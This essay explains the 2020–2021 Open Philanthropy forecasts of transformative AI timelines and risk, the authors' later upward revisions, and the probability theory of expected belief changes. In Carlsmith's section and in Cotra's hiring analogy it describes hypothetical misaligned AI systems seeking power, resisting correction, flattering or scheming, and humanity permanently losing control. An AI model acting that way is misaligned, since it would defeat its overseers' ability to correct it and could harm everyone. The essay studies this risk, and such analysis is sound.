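# What the authors' upward revisions of the 2020–2021 AI forecasts imply for moderate optimism about AI risk

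## The 2020–2021 reports and the moderate view they supported

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence with an impact on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In 2020 and 2021, four people at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation, published estimates of when it might arrive and how likely it was to end in disaster. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson estimated the date, and Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, summarized the findings for general readers in "The Most Important Century", a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. They estimated that transformative AI was probably decades away, with a real but modest chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

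Those numbers fitted what can be called moderate optimism, the view that AI poses a serious existential risk but that gradual progress, workable methods and timely correction make a good outcome much more likely than not. In 2022 and 2023, several of the authors published upward revisions, towards either earlier transformative AI or a higher probability of catastrophe. A forecaster can make either change without the other. How much the revisions weaken moderate optimism depends on which of the original numbers it relied on, and how heavily.

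### Why one foundation's numbers carried weight

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, dominated funding for work on AI risk. In early 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that it had $20 billion, which he thought was probably most of the money in the field.

The foundation wanted the reports to guide its own spending. Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan in May 2021 that the foundation could put more money into AI risk if there was a plausible case, with a probability in the tens of percent, for transformative AI within ten to twenty years. It could also be choosier about where the money went, since it would have a fair idea of which institutions would build the systems and with what techniques. If the plausible dates were forty to eighty years away, slower investments would look better, such as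 work with high-school students or broad education in careful reasoning. The year 2036 recurs in these reports because of the same planning. In 2016 Karnofsky had written that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

Cotra's report became well known outside the foundation. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, thought it likely in 2022 that the report had strongly influenced many safety researchers, although few people had read all of its 200-odd pages. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander called it the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra had presented it more tentatively. When she released the text in September 2020, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked readers not to pass the key graphs around, because the conclusions were not yet the foundation's institutional view and might contain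 errors.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when transformative AI would arrive by asking how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and in what year some developer could afford that much. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and defined a transformative model as one that would make the world economy grow ten times faster than now, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

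Cotra started from the human brain, which has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing roughly once a second. Carlsmith had argued in an earlier study that one firing is equivalent to about one to ten operations, which gives something like 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Cotra then made two adjustments, which she described to Filan. She lowered the estimate by a factor of ten because a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person. She then raised it by a factor of about a hundred because human engineering tends to lag behind evolution's, as cameras lag behind eyes. Her estimate for the model was therefore about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the figure for the brain.

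Running such a model is the cheap part. Finding it, by training, costs far more, and here the brain offers no single answer. For the cases she trusted most, Cotra used a formula:

Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, which Cotra put at around 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K and α come from measurements of how the need for training data grows with a network's size. H, the effective horizon length, is how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. It is very short for a language model, which gets feedback on every word it predicts. It may be ten minutes for a model that plays StarCraft, where the feedback is whether it won, and might be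 months for one that learns to run a research project. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long cases. She added three further anchors and weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What stands in for the training of a transformative model | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to adulthood, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
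| Short horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network on the scale of the brain, with feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
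| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | above 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra calculated the evolution figure by multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the combined computation of 10²¹ creatures with the nervous systems of small worms. For comparison, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

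She also gave no probability to compute requirements below 10²³ FLOP and discounted those up to 10²⁷ on a sliding scale. AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system, had needed about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million, and if that were enough for transformative AI, somebody would presumably have built it already. A very low requirement would also have meant world growth jumping from about 3% a year to 30% with nothing in between, which conflicted with her view that technology mostly advances continuously. Her dates therefore assumed gradual progress. She told Filan that if she had expected sudden change, they would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten.

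The other half of the calculation concerns what developers can afford. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Computation multiplied by this gain from algorithms is called *effective compute*. Finally, she assumed that spending on the largest training run doubles about every two years after 2025, capped at 1% of the largest economy's output.

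A simplified version of the calculation shows how it produces a date. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated that in 2021 it would cost around a million trillion dollars to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days to months. If hardware prices and the computation required each halve every two and a half years, the cost falls by a factor of four in that time. If the largest training budget is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two and a half years, it will match the cost around 2047, at roughly half a trillion dollars.

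Cotra did this calculation with a probability distribution for the computation required, spread over about 22 powers of ten, and single best guesses for the other quantities. The result is a *timeline*, a probability distribution over the date of arrival. Hers gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median, the date with half of the probability before it, fell in the early 2050s, and she rounded it to 2050. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra later gave her 2020 estimate for 2036 as roughly 15%, but the spreadsheet she had open during the conversation with Filan showed about 20%.

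The median was more robust than the probabilities for the early years. Cotra told Filan that giving all the anchors equal weight hardly moved the median but changed the odds for the next five or ten years, the period the foundation cared about most. Starting the largest budget at $100 billion instead of $1 billion would have raised the chance within five years from 3% to 10%. Assuming no algorithmic progress would have lowered the chance by 2036 from 20% to 12%. Algorithmic progress was the component she had researched least, and her estimate of it later proved to be her largest error.

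### Davidson's outside view and Karnofsky's summary

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) set aside almost everything about how AI works. He asked when someone should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they knew only how long people have been trying to build it, how much effort they have put in, and that they have not succeeded yet. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can, so his target differs a little from Cotra's.

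In the simplest version, as Epoch AI explains it, each calendar year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and each failed year is evidence that the chance is low. The classic formula, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. When the field began and n was zero, this would have given even odds of success in the first year, which is absurd. Davidson started from a much lower first-year chance, based on the record of other ambitious research goals. He also tried versions in which a trial is a fixed amount of research labour or computation. Since both have been growing fast, these versions count many more trials in the coming years, which raises the probability of success.

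*Report on semi-informative priors* (Davidson, 2021) gave a central estimate of about 8% by 2036, with other reasonable inputs giving 1% to 18%. For 2100, it gave 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. These figures are much lower than Cotra's for the same years, as one would expect from a method that ignores the evidence about what neural networks can do. Even so, an 8% chance within sixteen years is not small for an estimate based on almost no information, and it is the starting point for anyone who then considers the technology itself.

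Karnofsky's estimates were close to Cotra's for mid-century and fell between Cotra's and Davidson's for 2100. In *AI Timelines*, he gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He defined it more loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and had in mind systems that could automate all the human work that drives science and technology forward. He drew on Cotra's and Davidson's reports, a survey of AI researchers with a similar median forecast, and studies of long-run economic growth. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he described Cotra's model as the biggest input to his thinking apart from trusting other people.

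Karnofsky's essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on the date, and he did not treat 2050 or 2060 as a prediction. In his summary of Cotra's model, he judged it more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, because someone might well find a cheaper route than brute-force training. He stayed near its figures partly because he preferred to be cautious when making unusual claims, which here meant giving later dates.

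### Carlsmith's six premises

These forecasts don't cover how dangerous transformative AI would be. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examined one such danger, that AI systems could gain power over people because their objectives are not the ones their developers intended. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue its developers' intended aims, including when it is highly capable and nobody is watching. The worry is that power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable system with the wrong objective would have a reason to acquire power and resist correction, unlike a melting reactor or a crashing plane.

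Carlsmith's argument concerns what he called APS systems. They have *advanced* capability, which means they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They do agentic *planning*, making and carrying out plans based on models of the world. They also have *strategic* awareness, which means those models represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans with reasonable accuracy. He broke the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

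| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with damage above about $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
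| 5. This scales up until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product, 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, is about 5%. Carlsmith offered this as a rough estimate. When he used low-end and high-end values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and recent conversations.

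Much of the apparent comfort in the 5% comes from the top two rows, which leave a 48% chance that APS systems are infeasible by 2070 or that nobody has much reason to build them. Those cases count as safe. The other four premises multiply to about 10%, twice the overall estimate. This is the *conditional risk*, the probability of existential catastrophe given that the relevant systems get built.

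By the same arithmetic, earlier dates alone can raise the total only so far. If someone became certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and changed nothing else, the total would rise from about 5% to about 8%. A much higher total requires more pessimism about the incentives, alignment, or humanity's capacity to catch and correct failures. Carlsmith remarked that his main arguments do not depend on when the systems arrive, although the date affects how much people can learn about the risk from today's AI.

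The 5% estimate also covers only the period up to 2070 and excludes misuse, war and every other way AI might end badly. Carlsmith called this a "disturbingly substantive chance" that people alive today would see humanity permanently disempowered.

### The five premises of moderate optimism

None of the four authors wrote moderate optimism down as an argument with numbered steps. Their reports nevertheless supply most of what it needs:

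- A. There are probably decades in which to prepare.
- B. Progress is gradual, without a sudden leap from modest systems to overwhelming ones.
- C. Methods built on present-day machine learning can align advanced systems well enough.
- D. Failures appear early, in a limited form.
- E. Developers and governments respond to them.

Premise A rests on Cotra's median of about 2050 and Karnofsky's of about 2060, with support from Davidson's low figures. It is also the easiest premise to misread, because a median of 2050 is compatible with a serious chance of a much earlier date, as the authors said. Cotra told Filan she was uncertain between ten years and eighty. Open Philanthropy had been betting on the ten-to-twenty-year case even before her report was finished, and she thought the report supported that bet. The people who published the long medians were therefore not planning as if they had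 until 2050.

Premise B concerns *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from partly automating research and other work to far exceeding humans. Cotra expected it to be at least somewhat gradual. She thought that if transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, impressive advances in several fields should appear in the 2030s and 2040s. A form of the same belief led her to rule out cheap training runs, so premise A depends partly on B. If progress can jump, the long timelines lose some of their support too. Carlsmith put less emphasis than earlier writers on an extremely rapid escalation in capabilities. But he also did not think the danger required one, and his 5% estimate already assumes that progress may well be gradual.

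The main support for premise C is the 40% in Carlsmith's third row, which leaves a 60% chance that aligned systems are not much harder to build than misaligned ones. Cotra told Filan it was plausible that the first reasonable method would work once people had fixed its problems. In that method, well-trained human judges reward a model for good behaviour, and other models help them see what matters. She wanted researchers to start practising on systems that already knew more than their judges, for example by getting a language model to give honest legal advice to people who know no law. She also took seriously the possibility that alignment would need one or more major new ideas. In "Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard With Modern Deep Learning", written for Cold Takes, she compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a vast company and must hire an adult to run it, with no good way to tell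 an honest candidate from a flatterer or a schemer.

Premise D is about *warning shots*, visible and limited failures that show a larger danger while there is still time to act. Carlsmith treated them as one way humanity might correct its course, and they help explain why he gave only 40% to the step from trillion-dollar damage to a permanent loss of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, had claimed that no alarm would sound before someone trained a model capable of causing human extinction. Cotra found this far from obvious, but she proposed building the alarms, in the form of benchmarks and records of damage, with thresholds agreed in advance at which developers would pause. She called this work important and "pretty neglected", so in 2021 premise D depended partly on institutions that did not exist yet.

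Premise E, the response, had the thinnest support. Carlsmith's 40% again allows for it, since he expected feedback from failures to make developers and governments more cautious. But the COVID-19 pandemic had just given both Cotra and Karnofsky a discouraging example. Cotra had not expected governments to impose lockdowns, and when they did, she thought better of what societies will attempt. On balance, though, she became more worried about how people would handle AI. Most of the failures she could picture involved people who never came to care about the risk, and the pandemic added another kind, in which the whole world is watching and the response is barely better than doing nothing. Karnofsky feared that transformative AI could play out like a slower pandemic with higher stakes, in which anyone who looks at the best analyses can see the case for acting, but institutions fail to act because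 the situation fits none of their routines.

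## What the authors said when they revised

Carlsmith was the first of the four to publish a higher number, raising his estimate of the risk in May 2022 without giving reasons. Cotra moved her forecast dates earlier in August 2022 and explained the change at length. Davidson published a new model in January 2023. Karnofsky commented on the risk in late 2022 and apparently again in December 2025. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it cannot have caused Carlsmith's or Cotra's revision.

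### Cotra's new dates

Cotra had finished most of the work on her report by July 2020 and spent the next two years mainly thinking about AI. Over that time, very short timelines became much more common on LessWrong, the forum where she had posted the report, and in parts of the machine-learning community. Her own timelines shortened too. She said this happened gradually, and that no sharp change of mind had prompted her to write.

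| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2030 | about 8% | about 15% |
| Chance by 2036 | about 15% | about 35% |
| Chance by 2050 | about 50% | about 60% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |

Her forecast changed most for the early years. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which roughly tripled the odds, from 3:17 to 7:13. In effect, she treated what she had seen and worked out since 2020 as about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. Her odds for 2050 rose only by half, from 1:1 to 3:2.

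The new 35% was still within the range she gave in 2020, when her conservative and aggressive estimates for 2036 were 2% and 45% (reproduced in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*). She had moved most of the way from her best guess to her aggressive estimate.

Readers found the shape of the new forecast odd. Cotra's figures imply that the probability of transformative AI rises by nearly four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year until 2050. She explained that developers were increasing their spending quickly from a low base, which raised the chance of success each year. If transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing that spending as quickly. One reader accepted the argument but pointed out that nobody could be sure the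 slowdown would come around 2040. Cotra expected her numbers to stay volatile and to shift again with more reflection.

### A lower bar for transformative AI

The first item on Cotra's list was a change in the milestone she was forecasting. In 2020, she thought a transformative model would need to do almost everything a person can do remotely, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought automating most of AI research and engineering would be enough. She expected this to speed up AI research and soon produce much better systems, which would automate the rest of science. She credited Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, two longtime researchers of AI forecasting and risk, with helping her see this.

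She gave the example of a field that needs ten more years to learn how to train an AI scientist. If it suddenly had AI systems that made its own work ten times faster, it would need only one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

Part of the ten-year shift in her median therefore comes from a change in definition. Choosing an easier milestone gives an earlier date, even if the forecaster has learned nothing about the speed of progress. But if automated AI research leads to automated science within a year or so, the harder milestone also comes sooner, and people have less time to prepare.

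Cotra's example of a tenfold acceleration from automating AI researchers assumes that human labour is the main constraint on research. One reader objected that computation is a serious constraint even in many small experiments, and more so in work at the largest scale. Replacing the researchers would not make the computers faster. To the extent that the objection is right, automation would speed up research much less than tenfold, and more of Cotra's revision comes from a change of definition.

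### Less need for costly training

The lower bar also reduced her estimate of the effective horizon length, which is how long a model works before it gets feedback. She thought learning itself was the ability most likely to require a long horizon. To get a model that masters new skills efficiently, developers might have to train it on many complete examples of mastering a skill, such as a hard video game or a new kind of mathematics. If each example takes as long as a person would need to learn the skill, training becomes very expensive. This possibility had raised her median estimate of the horizon to several hours.

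Cotra saw nothing between 2020 and 2022 to suggest that such training took less compute than she had thought, and she rejected two results that others offered as evidence. The first was that language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples, such as two sentences translated from English into French. She did not count this as learning a hard skill, because a bilingual person would see the pattern immediately. The second was that a system called EfficientZero learned to play video games after a couple of hours' experience of each. In her view, it spent those hours learning basic facts, such as which way the paddle moves or that touching an enemy is fatal, which a person would grasp in about 15 to 60 seconds.

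Cotra changed her mind about whether the first transformative models would need to learn efficiently. AI research consists largely of code, and developers have plenty of it to train on, including public repositories, their own internal code and records of their engineers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in the program, whereas much of the thinking behind a biology experiment never reaches the published paper. A model could make up for slow learning by trying huge numbers of small changes to network designs and training methods. A reader doubted that this would be enough, since the easy improvements might run out before they produced anything able to automate the other sciences. Cotra still expected AI systems to become efficient learners eventually, but only after less efficient coding models had greatly accelerated the research.

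Cotra also added a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain. Her short-horizon case from 2020 had covered horizons from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a typical value of about 32, while a language model gets feedback after about one second. Training compute is proportional to the horizon in her formula, so going from 32 seconds to one lowers the requirement from about 10³¹ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁹. She had thought of this in 2020 but had not modelled it separately. It seemed more important once she had lowered the bar for transformative AI.

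### Faster investment, continued scaling and cheaper hardware

In the original report, Cotra extended past trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending into the future without giving them much thought. Shulman pointed out that these trends depend on one another, and Davidson worked out how. Profitable AI products attract more money for research on chips and algorithms, so progress should outpace the historical trend. AI systems that are not yet transformative can also do some of the research.

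Cotra discussed events in the world only after these arguments. In 2020, she had given an 80% chance that the methods of the time would produce a transformative model if developers scaled them up by a large but not astronomical amount. Deep learning could have stalled in the following two years, but it didn't. She had expected it not to, so this raised her confidence only modestly.

Progress on some benchmarks had surprised Cotra more. A method that starts from the size of the brain is of little use for predicting what AI will be able to do next year. She compared using it that way to asking how well a mouse could write code if people had bred mice for that purpose for millennia. She had therefore been inclined to trust professional forecasters on near-term questions, but AI improved notably faster than they predicted on several benchmarks that nobody had picked for their dramatic results.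 She was unsure how much this should change her views, and thought she might not have changed them enough. A reader noted that the evidence came from just four benchmarks, and that two of them accounted for most of the surprise.

Cotra's last reason was that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Her estimate was 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the true figure was nearly ten times higher. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists three causes. Cotra used an older chip, the V100, although its successor was two to three times more powerful. She used rental prices, which are two to three times what large companies pay. She also assumed that training runs achieve a third of a chip's theoretical speed, a share that later rose to about half. Cotra multiplied the three factors (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5) to get a correction of about 9.4.

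She ranked this error last even though it was nearly tenfold, and the simplified calculation based on Karnofsky's figures shows why. In that calculation, the gap between the cost of training and the largest budget narrows eightfold every two and a half years. Making computation 9.4 times cheaper therefore brings the date forward by only slightly more than one such period, from about 2047 to about 2044.

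Cotra's list of reasons for her 2022 revision doesn't correct the speed of algorithmic progress. One reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, since newer data suggested they double every year. She therefore seems to have left uncorrected what turned out to be the largest error in the 2020 report.

A critic later quoted Cotra as attributing the updates largely to further thought and conversation, and less to events in the world. Her ranking fits this, since her top four reasons are all changes in how she pictured or modelled the problem, and the two about recent AI progress come fifth and sixth.

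### Reasons for later dates

Some developments between 2020 and 2022 pointed the other way. Cotra was surprised that companies had not found more practical uses for language models, such as personal assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, or coding tools that people liked better than OpenAI's early tool, Codex. Hadshar notes that Cotra also lowered her odds that a developer would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025.

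The remaining reason concerned training data. Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a network grows in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power of 0.8, so that a network twice as large needs about 1.74 times as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that developers make the best use of their computation when data grows in direct proportion to parameters, so a network twice as large should get twice as much data. This became known as the Chinchilla result. Since Cotra had fixed the size of a transformative model by comparison with the brain, she now had to allow for more data.

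Several readers thought this was backwards. Chinchilla was a more efficient way to train, and developers could still use the old one, so these readers didn't see how it could make transformative AI harder to build. The right response depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Someone who believes that the model must be as large as the brain, and that the brain learns about as efficiently as possible for its size, should add the computation needed to train on the extra data. Someone who instead asks how much computation it takes to reach a certain level of performance should expect AI to reach that level sooner. The critics concluded that Cotra was relying too heavily on the comparison with the brain.

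Cotra considered all of these reasons much weaker than the ones for earlier dates. Still, the news from those two years was mixed. AI improved faster than some forecasters expected, but large spending and useful products appeared more slowly than she had thought likely. Most of the revision therefore depends on her arguments about automating AI research.

Cotra also continued to reject some ideas common among people with short timelines. She did not expect AI systems to become far more general all at once because someone had stumbled on a "deep core of intelligence". When a reader suggested that the ability to automate AI research was such a core, she replied that coding models already helped researchers a little and would take over increasingly complex parts of the work. She thought this expansion could be rapid, but she did not expect a sudden change after a long quiet period. She gave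 only about a 15% chance that anyone would train transformative AI for less than $10 billion. Her revision therefore shortened the preparation time in premise A but kept premise B, gradual progress, although she now expected the later stages to follow each other more quickly.

Her post also contains one new hope for alignment. If fairly limited systems can speed up AI research, they might also speed up alignment research in the last months before anyone builds a system capable of taking over the world. She was not sure how realistic this was. She did not think the new dates should change the foundation's budget much, because it already wanted to spend more on AI risk than it did but lacked the capacity to find and assess good grants. The practical change she expected was to be more forceful when trying to recruit people.

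### Carlsmith's unexplained note and his later essay

In May 2022, thirteen months after making his report public, Carlsmith added a one-sentence note that his estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 had risen from about 5% to more than 10%. He did not explain why or say which of his six premises had changed.

Even if he had become certain of his first two premises, his original probabilities for the other four would still multiply to only 9.9%. If he reached the new figure by the same method, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of those four. Unlike Cotra's revision, then, his cannot come from earlier dates alone, and it bears directly on the conditional risk.

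A year later, Carlsmith described in an essay how his attitude to the evidence had changed. He first heard about AI risk in 2013 and came to find the arguments strong enough to take seriously, but he still could not picture the danger, and part of him still expected normal life. At the time, he thought this might mean he should be more sceptical of the arguments. By 2023, he gave his sceptical gut feeling less weight.

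Carlsmith had noticed that his feelings kept reacting to things he already expected. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but trying one of the newest still alarmed him. The same thing happened with the idea that people might be living in a computer simulation. In April 2023, a group of researchers put 25 artificial agents into a small simulated world, where the agents held a Valentine's Day party. Reading about this made the simulation idea feel more plausible to him. Yet a year earlier he would have said that such an experiment was very likely to happen, and a friend had told him months before that simulations would soon contain intelligent agents. If an expected event changes how plausible something feels to a person, the earlier feeling didn't fully reflect what the person already knew.

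Carlsmith called this an avoidable mistake. He still thought gut feelings could carry useful information, and he warned that people who urge others to ignore them are sometimes trying to get past a sensible defence. He also wrote that he had been saying "oops" about various things. His essay may supply part of the missing explanation for the 2022 note, but many of its examples date from 2023, after the note, and it is chiefly about what probability theory allows people to expect of their own future beliefs.

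Carlsmith also observed in the essay that the world's sympathy for concerns about AI had slightly surprised some pessimists. This modestly supports premise E, that developers and governments respond to the danger.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In January 2023, Davidson published a model he called a compute-centric framework. Like Cotra, he compared the computation needed to train very capable AI with what developers could afford, but he replaced her fixed trends with a feedback loop. In this loop, research spending improves chips and algorithms, the improvements make larger training runs possible, and larger runs produce AI systems that can do more of the research.

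Davidson's median for AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks was about 2043. His model also estimated the length of the takeoff, which Cotra's 2020 model did not. Davidson thought it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His model has no sudden leap, and in that sense it supports premise B. But three years is little time for governments to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out.

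Davidson deliberately left out nearly everything about how AI works when he made his 2021 estimate of 8% by 2036, whereas his newer estimate of 2043 depends on that information. The two estimates answer different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how far his own opinion moved, if it did.

The report's publication date, two months after ChatGPT's release, also misleadingly suggests that it was a reaction. According to someone who helped build the model, the basic version existed as a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson spent the following year adding features, collecting comments and testing how far the results depended on his assumptions, and had an almost final report well before ChatGPT. This recollection dates from about four years later, but it fits the foundation's usual practice of long expert reviews and Cotra's acknowledgement, in August 2022, of Davidson's work on the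 subject.

*Ajeya Cotra*, a compilation of passages from Astral Codex Ten, attributes part of Cotra's move to 2040 to reading Davidson's framework and finding it convincing. Her 2040 and his 2043 are close partly because his work influenced her forecast, so they are not two independent confirmations that transformative AI is nearer than the foundation had thought.

### Karnofsky's range

Karnofsky is the hardest of the four to classify. In late 2022, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident that an AI takeover would or would not happen, meaning anyone who put the odds under 10% or over 90%. He did not give a number of his own within that range. This does not count as an upward revision because there is no old estimate and new one to compare.

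Karnofsky's remark is also compatible with moderate optimism. Someone who puts the risk at 15% or 20% is within his range and still thinks a good outcome much more likely than not. Carlsmith's original 5% would be outside the range if both men meant the same event, but they may not have, because Carlsmith's figure only covered the period up to 2070 and Karnofsky set no deadline.

In December 2025, a commenter who was apparently Karnofsky joined an online argument about the foundation's old forecasts. The attribution depends on his discussing Karnofsky's past views as his own. He wrote that if he gave a similar range now, the top would be lower, maybe around 50%. This was tentative and he gave no reason, but it is a move towards lower risk. He also seemed to suggest that he had held roughly the earlier range for most of the period under discussion. If so, he already held that view when he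 made it public in 2022.

On dates, the same commenter pointed to an existing post as the best account of his thinking in November 2021 and for several years before. This describes his old view and doesn't revise the medians in his essays. Cotra's model had been his biggest input, but he had also relied on the survey of AI researchers and on Davidson's 2021 method, which gave about 50% and 13% by 2060, respectively, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. Cotra's update changed neither, so we can't simply assume that his dates also moved by ten years.

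### The reasons by kind

Sorting these reasons takes some judgement. Cotra's lower bar is a changed definition, but she also gave an argument about how quickly other kinds of automation would follow. Her hardware correction mostly fixed a mistake, although the better use of chips was partly a new development. The label "new observation" for the smaller chance of a $1 billion training run is inferred from the kind of forecast it was.

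| Author | Stated reason | Direction | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Automating AI research is enough to be transformative | Earlier | Changed definition |
| Cotra | The first such systems need not learn new skills efficiently | Earlier | Further reasoning |
| Cotra | A language model the size of the brain might be enough | Earlier | Further reasoning |
| Cotra | AI progress increases spending and speeds up research | Earlier | Further reasoning |
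| Cotra | Deep learning continued to improve with scale | Earlier | New observation |
| Cotra | Some benchmarks rose faster than forecasters expected | Earlier | New observation |
| Cotra | A dollar bought nearly ten times more computation in 2020 than she had assumed | Earlier | Corrected mistake |
| Cotra | Large networks need more training data | Later | New observation |
| Cotra | Companies were slow to turn language models into useful products | Later | New observation |
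| Cotra | A $1 billion training run by 2025 looked less likely | Later | New observation |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | None given | Higher risk | Unknown |
| Carlsmith, 2023 | His sceptical gut feeling had ignored things he already knew | Higher risk | Corrected mistake |
| Davidson | Investment and automated research form a feedback loop | No comparable earlier estimate | Further reasoning |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | The hopes and dangers are too uncertain for confidence either way | No comparable earlier estimate | Further reasoning |
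| Karnofsky, 2025 (apparently) | None given | Lower top of the range | Unknown |

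## What probability theory says about repeated upward revisions

Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate of the risk in thirteen months, and over two years Cotra more than doubled her probability of transformative AI by 2036. Revisions this large may lead readers to suspect that the first numbers were careless, or that more increases are coming. Probability theory limits how far a consistent reasoner can expect to revise an estimate, which helps to separate an ordinary change of mind from a mistake, though it can't settle which numbers were right.

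### Why a predictable change is allowed

In his 2023 essay, Carlsmith used an example about GPT-6, a language model that OpenAI had not yet built. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%. If it isn't, they will put it at 10%. Their probability today should be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each one is:

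0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

This forecaster is 80% sure of becoming more worried but still has no reason to raise the 42% in advance, because the likely rise is small and the unlikely fall is large. An 80% chance of rising 8 points and a 20% chance of falling 32 points both average out to 6.4 points, so they cancel.

A consistent reasoner's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives the law of iterated expectations as another name for this rule. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect the next change to go in one direction, as long as the less likely change in the other direction would be proportionally larger.

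Carlsmith also described how people break the rule. Another forecaster says they would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if GPT-6 turned out to be frightening and 10% otherwise. They think a frightening GPT-6 is 80% likely, which makes the risk 18% overall. They agree that if it is frightening, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. This looks like a good deal because they expect to value the ticket at $20 by then. But GPT-6 scares them far more than they imagined, and they put the risk at 50%. They now have to sell for $30 a ticket they value at $50, because they misjudged how they would react to a frightening model.

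### The limit on large increases

The same rule limits how often a probability can multiply. Suppose someone's probability is p, and q is the chance that it will ever reach k times p. They write down their probability the moment it first gets that high, or write down their final probability if it never does. Averaged over everything that might happen, the number they write down must equal p. With chance q it is at least kp, and otherwise it is at least zero, so the average is at least q × kp. This gives:

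q × kp ≤ p, so q ≤ 1/k

A consistent reasoner gives at most a 50% chance that their probability of an event will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever rise tenfold.

So in 2021, Carlsmith should have thought it slightly less than 50% likely that his estimate would ever rise above 10%. He later made this point about himself and asked whether he had received evidence worrying enough to justify the change. But an event with a probability of nearly 50% is not very surprising, so the doubling alone is weak evidence that he had reasoned badly.

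Cotra's estimate for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, a factor of 2.3, so the chance of such a rise was at most about 43%. If the two authors had worked independently, the chance of both increases would have been at most about 21%. But they were colleagues who followed the same technology and read each other's work, so the true limit is closer to 43%. People also discuss these two authors partly because their estimates changed, which makes the coincidence even less striking.

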